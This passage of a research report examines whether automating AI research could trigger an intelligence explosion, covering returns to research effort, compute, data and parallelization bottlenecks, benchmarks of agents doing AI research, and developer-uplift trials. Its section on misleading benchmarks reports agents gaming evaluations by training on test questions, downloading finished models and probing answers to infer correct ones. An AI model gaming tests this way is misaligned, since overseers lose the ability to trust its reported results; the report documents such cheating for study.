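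Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' output is only part of research effort. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would be only 4.4% per point, which would give the loop just over a quarter of the strength it needs to accelerate.

Two of their assumptions could hide a stronger loop. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent improvements may have mattered more than early ones. If only the last 8 of the 16 points had produced the fourfold gain, each would have added 19%, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

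The other assumption is that r equals 1. If efficiency has grown slightly more than sevenfold a year while effort has tripled, r is about 1.8, and a fourfold benefit to engineers is enough for the loop to sustain itself. The tenfold estimate and the top of Ho and Whitfill's range are both consistent with efficiency growth that fast. But effort has probably grown faster too, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Recent data could therefore make a self-sustaining loop look either more or less likely.

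### Naam's estimate of a much weaker loop

The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a more sceptical conclusion from the same model. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he later calls this calibration tentative.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the value of a capability point differently, and their method shows how a gap that large can arise. They treat a better model as equivalent to more copies of the old one. From older studies of the trade-off between training and running models, they infer that one index point is worth roughly 15 to 30% more copies. Total research effort rises by that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If the share is 10%, a point adds only 1.5 to 3%. The threshold for acceleration is about 15%, so the loop is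 5 to 10 times too weak, which matches Naam's range.

Companies do not publish this share, and they can change it quickly. If a point is worth 30% more copies, the loop reaches the threshold once running AI takes up slightly more than half of research spending. If it is worth only 15%, even spending the entire budget on running AI would not quite be enough, unless r is above 1. The method also assumes that companies already divide their budgets efficiently. A company that has not yet adjusted to better AI may spend too little on it, which would make the loop look weaker than it could be. The 15 to 30% range combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

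Naam also reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. That is about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens. The number of experiments is an imperfect measure of research effort, because AI may have made each experiment more informative. A shortage of chips may also have held the number down, but that would support Naam's conclusion, since the loop would face the same shortage.

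Of the two calculations, Cunningham and colleagues' is the better upper estimate of the loop's strength up to mid-2026, because it uses a generous figure for the benefit to engineers. Naam's range is plausible for a company that still spends little on running AI. Neither calculation supports the claim that the loop was already sustaining itself. They also give little assurance about the next few years, because spending on AI researchers could rise several-fold in that time and METR, in its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, attributed most of a recent acceleration there to AI.

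### Data and experiments that would narrow the range

The easiest way to improve the estimate of r would be for companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experimental compute and running AI, and how each part has grown. These figures would also replace the guess about the share spent on AI. Knowing the training compute of models released since 2024 would show how much of their improvement came from algorithms. Measuring efficiency at several scales would show how much of that gain depends on ever larger training runs.

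Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to make progress on this question, because the historical data are weak. A company could randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their results. That would be expensive with human staff, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. A company could also ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, which would be cheaper still.

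To measure how strong the loop is now, a company could randomly assign older and newer models to its researchers. The models should be several index points apart, because the effect of a single point would be hard to detect. If they were 5 points apart, researchers with the newer model would complete about 54% more research than the others if each point added 9%, and more than twice as much if each point added the 17% needed for a self-sustaining loop. The trial would have to count completed research, because researchers can produce more code or tokens without making proportionally more discoveries.

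## Checking for bottlenecks in compute, data, human tasks and time

Even with r well above 1, AI progress would not accelerate for long if something other than research effort ran short. Chan and colleagues consider shortages of compute and data, tasks that AI can't do, and steps that simply take time. Nobody has shown that any of these would prevent an explosion, but the evidence on all of them is thin.

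### Compute

AI researchers need chips both to run and to do experiments. If automation gave a laboratory a thousand times as many researchers but no new chips, they could design experiments more carefully and learn more from each one, but they could not run a thousand times as many experiments of the same size. How much the extra researchers would add depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as researchers, can replace another, such as chips.

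The table applies the formula that economists usually use for this, and assumes that researchers and compute matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times the researchers | Most that extra researchers could ever achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | no limit |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 0.89 | 16 times | about 300 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
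| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

If the elasticity is above 1, the threshold for acceleration is still r > 1. If it is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r halves, so the 1.39 in the 17-month example would fall to about 0.69. Below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so acceleration could continue only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

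They estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that decade. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should then buy a lot more compute per employee. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads to 2% more compute per employee.

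With 27 yearly observations, this method gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make a compute bottleneck unlikely. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments (runs close in size to the largest current models) that it could support. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

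The results are opposite because the two prices moved in opposite directions. A unit of compute became cheaper, but models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, companies moved spending from staff to compute. A company that spends more of its budget on something as it gets cheaper is probably using it to replace something else, but if that thing is getting more expensive, the company probably can't do without it.

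How much a shortage of compute would slow AI research depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models to remain useful. If they don't, AI researchers could make up for the shortage by planning better. If they do, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of useful experiments. Better algorithms would not raise that number, because they make experiments and final training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

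The data are too weak to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. You's estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies a ratio of nine to one. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the result if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, the near-zero elasticity could be badly wrong. Assuming a constant ratio also means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the inputs they were studying.

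The high elasticity estimate is also fragile, falling to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. That value would rule out endless acceleration, but a thousandfold increase in researchers would still multiply research effort by 16, enough for a burst of very fast progress. In a paper with Cunningham and others, Whitfill and Wu call the findings inconclusive.

Developers already extrapolate from small experiments using scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's accuracy from the results of much smaller ones. If findings at a thousandth of frontier scale always held at full scale, the compute for one frontier run would be enough for a thousand useful experiments. But the number of experiments would still be fixed, although higher. To get past this limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, learning as much from ever smaller runs.

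It will probably be difficult to judge new designs using only small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones, so a laboratory that tested only small models could have underrated it. They also mention ways to reduce the need for compute, such as more efficient experiments and improvements that researchers can work out without running any.

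The forum post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an AI company with the usual amount of compute but far fewer researchers and much less time. The post argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should expect many fast AI researchers to make much more. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that only compute matters, but losing researchers can slow research more than adding them speeds it up. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between researchers and compute, cutting the workforce to a tenth reduces research effort to less than a fifth, while a workforce ten times as large less than doubles research effort.

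### Data

Language models have learned mainly from text written by people, and the supply grows slowly. Chan and colleagues cite a projection by Villalobos and colleagues (2024) that internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Expert demonstrations may also run out, because people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that already outperforms them.

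AI-generated (synthetic) data can replace some human-written text, and reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks can replace many human demonstrations. But reinforcement learning works only if the model succeeds at least occasionally and the checks recognise success. Each attempt also uses compute, so a company that solves its data problem this way needs more chips.

Much of AI research suits this method. For example, an agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the new version is faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to verify, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with new model architectures, which take a lot of resources to test.

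In medicine, a model might propose a thousand drug candidates in an afternoon, but finding out which ones work takes laboratory experiments and clinical trials. A shortage of data could therefore hold back medicine while AI research accelerated. Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of narrow acceleration possible.

Researchers disagree about how serious a data shortage would be for AI as a whole. Ho and colleagues (2024) argue that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data, which would make a data bottleneck unlikely. If Millidge is right that much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from better data, a bottleneck is more likely.

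### Tasks that AI cannot do

A short calculation gives the effect of the work that AI can't speed up. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, takes it from Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program will run when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of working time that AI can accelerate, and S is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 90 of them 100 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 0.9 and the other 10 don't change, so the project takes 10.9 hours, which is only about nine times faster overall.

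Making the AI faster at the tasks it already does would now save little time. If it became 1,000 times faster instead of 100, the project would still take 10.1 hours. But if it stayed 100 times faster and also did half of the remaining human work, the project would take just under 6 hours, nearly 17 times faster than at the start. A project can speed up more than tenfold only if less than 10% of the original work stays at its original pace, however fast the rest becomes.

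The shares have to be shares of project time before automation. In the example, automation makes the laboratory nine times as fast, but human tasks grow from 10% of the project's time to 92%, because everything else now takes very little time. A visitor who saw only the automated laboratory might correctly conclude that people were holding it back, but wrongly conclude that AI was making little difference.

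Some of the work that AI speeds up will also run out of room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level program that runs on the chips at 50% efficiency. AI can make it at most twice as fast, even if it finds the improvement instantly.

Duraisamy calls the calculation simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks stay the same. A laboratory could reorganise its work, for example by replacing some human review with automatic tests. The economist Benjamin Jones allows for this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, where the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

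AI will also take over more tasks as it improves. In Tadepalli's model, each 1% improvement in AI technology reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do by a fixed percentage. Suppose that share starts at 10% and all tasks take equally long. If each improvement cuts the share by 1%, every doubling of the technology halves it, and the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 and then 40. If the cut is 0.1%, the first doubling raises the maximum only to 10.7 times.

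Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use a model of several research sectors to reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, as when better chips help software researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, and this holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

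In one simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and just 5% automation in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Because this result requires some automation outside software, it is weaker support for an explosion that comes from software alone. It is also unknown whether automation will be fast enough. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

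### Training runs and work that has to be done in order

The longest training runs now take three months or more. If a company trains every generation from scratch in three months, it can produce at most four generations a year, however quickly its researchers work. Ord's theorem rules out growth to infinity by a fixed date under such a delay, but progress could still be very fast. If each generation were four times as efficient as the last, efficiency would rise 256-fold in a year.

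More efficient training could shorten training runs. If efficiency rose tenfold, a 90-day run could reach the same capability in nine days. But a company in a race might keep the run at 90 days and train a better model. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AI coding agent, AlphaEvolve, had found improvements that cut the training time of its language models by 1%, which would save less than a day on a 90-day run.

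Companies can also keep improving a finished model through post-training, so a laboratory could upgrade its AI researchers several times between long pre-training runs. Chan and colleagues consider this a plausible way around the delay, but they say it is unclear how much post-training can improve a model and that nobody has direct evidence of the extent to which training time limits progress.

Research outside the main training run can also have steps that must happen in order. Suppose a project consists of 20 one-day experiments, and the choice of each depends on the result of the one before. Running them in order takes 20 days, whether the laboratory has ten researchers or a million. If each result could lead to any of three follow-up experiments, the laboratory could avoid waiting by running every possibility at once, but that would require about 1.7 billion experiments.

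The economist Phil Trammell thinks there is a limit to how many researchers can work productively at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he argues that standard growth models ignore this limit. In those models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. But if the limit were one million, expanding the workforce from one million to 20 million would achieve nothing until the limit rose.

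The tools that raise this ceiling include accurate simulators, which allow tests to run side by side, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Trammell calls them parallelization technology, and the result of automating research depends on how fast they improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard models still apply.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
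- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can make growth faster, but the growth rate doesn't keep rising.

This weakens arguments for an explosion that rely on estimates of r. An r below 1 still means that progress on fixed inputs will not explode, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to show that it will.

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion. AI agents can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people. Each agent may also become better at choosing experiments, which would help even if their number stayed the same. For now, though, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr.

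He says that researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling could rise. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, for a fixed period. This would show when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination software delays that point. In the experiments that Naam reviewed, each doubling of agents usually added no more than the one before. Those results are consistent with a ceiling but do not show how quickly it can rise.

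### Chips and power

AI could relieve a shortage of compute by helping to design and produce more chips, but this hardware loop is slow. If it takes two years to bring a better chip into production and install it in data centres, one round of the loop takes as long as eight three-month training runs.

The hardware loop may nevertheless be more likely than the software loop to keep accelerating once it starts. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought estimates a chance of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are judgements rather than measurements, but the order makes sense because a second factory can double production without a new idea, while each software improvement uses up one of the easier ideas.

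Electricity and money may limit the supply of compute before chip design does. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, could slow the growth of compute. The world's stock of AI chips would grow 36-fold in three years at the recent rate of about 3.3-fold a year, but only 3.4-fold at 1.5-fold a year. Software progress would probably slow as well, because it has depended on larger and larger training runs.

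The table lists what an observer could look for to tell whether each limit has begun to hold progress back.

| Limit | Observation that would show it binding | Observed so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | AI does far more research work, but algorithms improve only as fast as the number of large experiments grows | Unclear. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict. At OpenAI, experiments per researcher grew far more slowly than token use, which could reflect a shortage of chips. |
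| Data | Models keep improving at tasks with automatic checks but stall elsewhere, even with more compute | Not established. The projected shortage of internet data begins after 2028, and nobody knows how widely automatic checks can replace it. |
| Tasks that AI cannot do | AI gets faster at its share of the work, but projects stop getting shorter | Not so far. METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic in autumn 2026. |
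| Training time | New generations arrive no faster, and post-training adds little between them | Runs of three months or more exist, but there is no direct evidence of how much they limit progress. |
| Work that has to be done in order | Extra agents mostly duplicate work, and better coordination software does not help | Largely untested. Trammell's proposed experiment would measure it. |
| Chips and power | Growth in the stock of AI chips falls well below 3.3-fold a year although companies want more | Not in the growth figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, although local opposition has stopped some data-centre projects. |

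## Testing which parts of AI research the systems can do

How much the remaining human tasks slow AI research depends on which tasks they are. The work includes engineering (writing and fixing code), running experiments, proposing ideas, choosing which ideas to pursue, and judging what the results show. AI agents, which are systems that use a computer and work through many steps on their own, are now good at engineering and running experiments. They also propose reasonable ideas, but in the most demanding test so far they were poor at choosing which ideas to pursue and judging results.

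### Engineering

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that passes the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

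Anthropic warns that real training would not speed up 52-fold, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. In an early case of AI improving its own training infrastructure, AlphaEvolve made a far smaller gain, cutting the training time of Google's language models by 1%. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the search continues from the better ones.

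*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a larger task. Each agent gets a small language model fresh from pre-training, one benchmark on which to improve it, a single H100 chip and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model to write short Python functions. The agent's first training run was too slow and timed out after nearly six hours. It then cut the training data by 90%, fixed a missing-file problem and raised the model's score from 0 to 37%, for $4.62 in fees.

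The table shows results from March 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, averaged over four small models. The last row is an average over all seven benchmarks, weighted toward the harder ones.

| Benchmark | Untrained model | Untrained model with examples in the prompt | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
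| School mathematics | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Almost all of the agent's lead over the untrained model prompted with a few examples came from function calling, which means writing a correctly formatted command for another program. On the other six benchmarks, ten hours of training did little or no better than the examples. Expert teams built the official versions using thousands of hours of chip time, but those versions also had to perform well on a wide range of tasks. On function calling alone, one agent brought Google's Gemma model to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

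Scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 23.2% for Opus 4.6, released about five months later. But Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, a newer model, still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates a system's time horizon by fitting a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task, then finding the task length at which the curve passes 50%. The tasks include research engineering, general software engineering and short pieces of computer work, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

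| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from the revised estimates METR (2026) published in January. A further correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

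METR regards time-horizon estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few long tasks. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours, and each doubling of length halves a model's odds of success. A model that solves 16 of 20 eight-hour tasks has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to even after two doublings, so its horizon (the length at which it succeeds half the time) is 32 hours. A model that solves 18 of the 20 has odds of 9 to 1 and a horizon of 72 hours. Two extra successes more than double the estimate, though METR has tested neither model on tasks that long. The estimates are therefore good evidence of rapid progress on tasks of up to about a working day, but they can't show how much better one of the newest models is than another.

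### Research with a score to aim at

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They scored each method by the fraction it closed of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap.

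Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97% in five days, working in parallel and sharing their findings on a forum. They used 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. The agents proposed the methods and designed the experiments. People chose the problem, built the scoring system and gave each agent a different broad direction. Without those directions, the agents converged on a few approaches and ended with a lower score.

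The comparison favors the agents because the people only tuned known methods. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked, so their search was guided by scores on the final test. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another leading method failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance.

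In August, a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery of users. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train it out of a small model. A method counted only if it did not clearly damage the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. However, the check on general abilities was loose. Every winning method lowered the model's score for following precise instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 points, though the samples were too small to rule out chance.

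For comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety proposed 30 methods, covering seven of the behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had at most eight hours and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. In a separate test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

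Their last experiment comes closest to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. So a weaker model can do a useful part of its successor's training, at least as measured by the automated audits it was optimizing for.

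Results on other problems with a fixed score are uneven. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 improved on published machine-learning methods by 10.4% on average across 20 scientific benchmarks, but the average is about 5% without three large gains. On one task in *ResearchGym* (2026), the best of an agent's three runs scored 80 and the average was 31. A laboratory with an automatic score can compensate for this variation by running an agent many times and keeping the best result, but without a score someone has to judge which result is best.

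### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested this kind of judgement on its own staff's work. It picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude in early 2026 was about to take a detour. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's idea as better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

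Those moments were selected because the person had chosen poorly. On 127 others where the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that newer models have better judgement, but the 64% does not mean they choose better than researchers do.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) scores agents by how closely their decisions match those in human research projects. This can reveal where agents depart from normal practice, but it would also penalize an agent for making a better decision than the human researchers did.

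### Whole papers

Producing a complete paper requires every part of research. The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. Its developers described it in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026. They had entered three of its papers for blind review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and they withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Workshops usually have lower standards for acceptance than the conferences that host them. The main ACL 2025 conference accepted a paper by another system, Intology's Zochi, though people helped with the manuscript and the replies to reviewers.

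Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that a paper's acceptance is weak evidence of good research. When two NeurIPS conference committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. Developers can also submit many papers and mention only those accepted. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

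Numerical review scores can be just as uninformative. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gives papers by Anthropic's Claude Code agent an average of 5.45. Human submissions to ICLR 2025 average 5.34 if rejected and 5.59 if accepted, so the score barely separates the two groups.

### Open-ended questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues designed a different test, the shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the question.

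Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, with authors from the UK AI Security Institute, is about how the personas of language models are structured and how far developers can control them. The other, with authors from the University of Toronto, is about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from the data those predictions are based on. For each paper's question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for chips, its own computer and full access to the web. It could start helper agents and ask AI reviewers to criticise its drafts. The agents had five days, but the researchers added a sixth because the agents' own reviews still recommended rejection.

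The agents did all the engineering the research required. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, and they asked for a clearer rewrite of each paper. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed in advance had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

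But the agents settled on an approach far too soon. The one studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when the first of its three methods showed some promise. The one working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, based on small tests with artificial changes to the data. It had about 110 hours left but never changed its approach again, and it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had sought could work.

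Criticism didn't help the agents much. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of review, and it raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed better experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The graders rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly justified data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and dense writing. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, said it made "a huge leap" from a few failed signals to a general negative conclusion. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

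To check whether the model or its software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found real data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses. It had little left to test its best candidate properly, and it made no new contribution either.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. No human researcher attempted the questions in six days, so the study can't show how a person would have done under the same limits. The agents had to produce a paper and could not simply report failure, which may have encouraged the weak negative results. Still, a shortage of time or money can't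 easily explain why the Claude agents stopped exploring after a few hours. The results are good evidence that those models had poor research judgement, but the models predate GPT-6. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

### How benchmarks mislead

A benchmark stops being informative once models reach its ceiling, which is often below 100% because some questions or reference answers contain errors. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether an AI system can rerun the code behind a published study and get the same results. According to Anthropic, the success rate was about 20% in 2024, and models had saturated the benchmark 15 months later.

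High scores can also come from cheating. In PostTrainBench, some agents trained on the test questions or downloaded a finished model instead of training their own. Rank and colleagues use an AI judge to catch this, and they give any run it flags the untrained model's score. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out which answers were correct. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' tricks, and new ones appeared after the researchers tried to block them. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported result.

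A benchmark can become less useful even when nobody cheats, because developers start building systems for it. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares several systems designed for automated post-training, including one with human training expertise built into its tools. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates practice post-training tasks for a model to learn from. These systems may be useful in their own right, but their PostTrainBench scores are weaker evidence of how well AI can do research in general than the score of an agent not prepared for the test.

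The hardest problem to fix is that researchers mostly test what they can score automatically. On those tasks, people have already made much of the judgement by choosing the goal and how to measure it. This probably explains why human ideas added nothing in Chen and colleagues' study, while poor judgement ruined both papers in the shadow evaluations.

Anthropic argues that judgement of this kind matters less than it seems, because most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If most of it has a measurable goal, agents can already do much of it, and people will mainly need to choose good measures and check that the agents haven't gamed them. If progress depends more on questions like the two from NeurIPS, faster engineering will help much less.

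## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers and laboratories

An agent that does a day's engineering in an hour will not make its laboratory eight times as fast. The word "uplift" can refer to any of four quantities, and each is usually smaller than the one before:

- Task uplift is how much faster someone completes a given task with AI.
- Personal uplift is how much more valuable work someone produces in the same hours.
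- Company uplift is how much more research a company completes with the same staff and chips.
- Uplift in AI progress is how much faster models improve.

Most published figures concern tasks or individuals, while the case for an intelligence explosion depends on AI progress.

### METR's developer trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR of how AI affected the time programmers took to complete tasks. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks from mature projects, with which they had an average of five years' experience. The trial randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

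The programmers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is poor evidence about current models. Their mistake about their own speed matters more today than the slowdown, because companies still ask staff to estimate how much AI helps them.

The slowdown may also have depended on how well the programmers knew the code. An earlier trial at Google, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), gave 96 engineers the same complex task. Those with AI finished about 21% faster, though the margin of error was wide.

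METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to tasks taking 9% longer, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours without AI and two with it.

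Suppose a developer has one task like that and eight others that take two hours each, on which AI saves 5% of the time. AI reduces the total from 36 hours to about 17. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of only 5%.

The first trial had some of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Developers now also find it harder to say how long each task took, because they work on something else while an agent runs.

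METR is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, or setting the tasks itself. If METR set the tasks, developers couldn't hold back the ones that suit AI, but the results would apply less directly to the work they normally choose. METR could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, but then even more people might refuse to take part.

### From tasks to a person's output

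AI helps with only part of most jobs, and it changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) illustrates both effects with an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on code. A document takes an hour with or without AI, but AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one. The engineer still divides the day equally, so the number of code changes rises from 0.8 a day to four.

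| What the calculation compares | Uplift |
|---|---|
| Time needed for the old workload, without and with AI | 1.67 times |
| Value of a day's work, with and without AI | 2.24 times |
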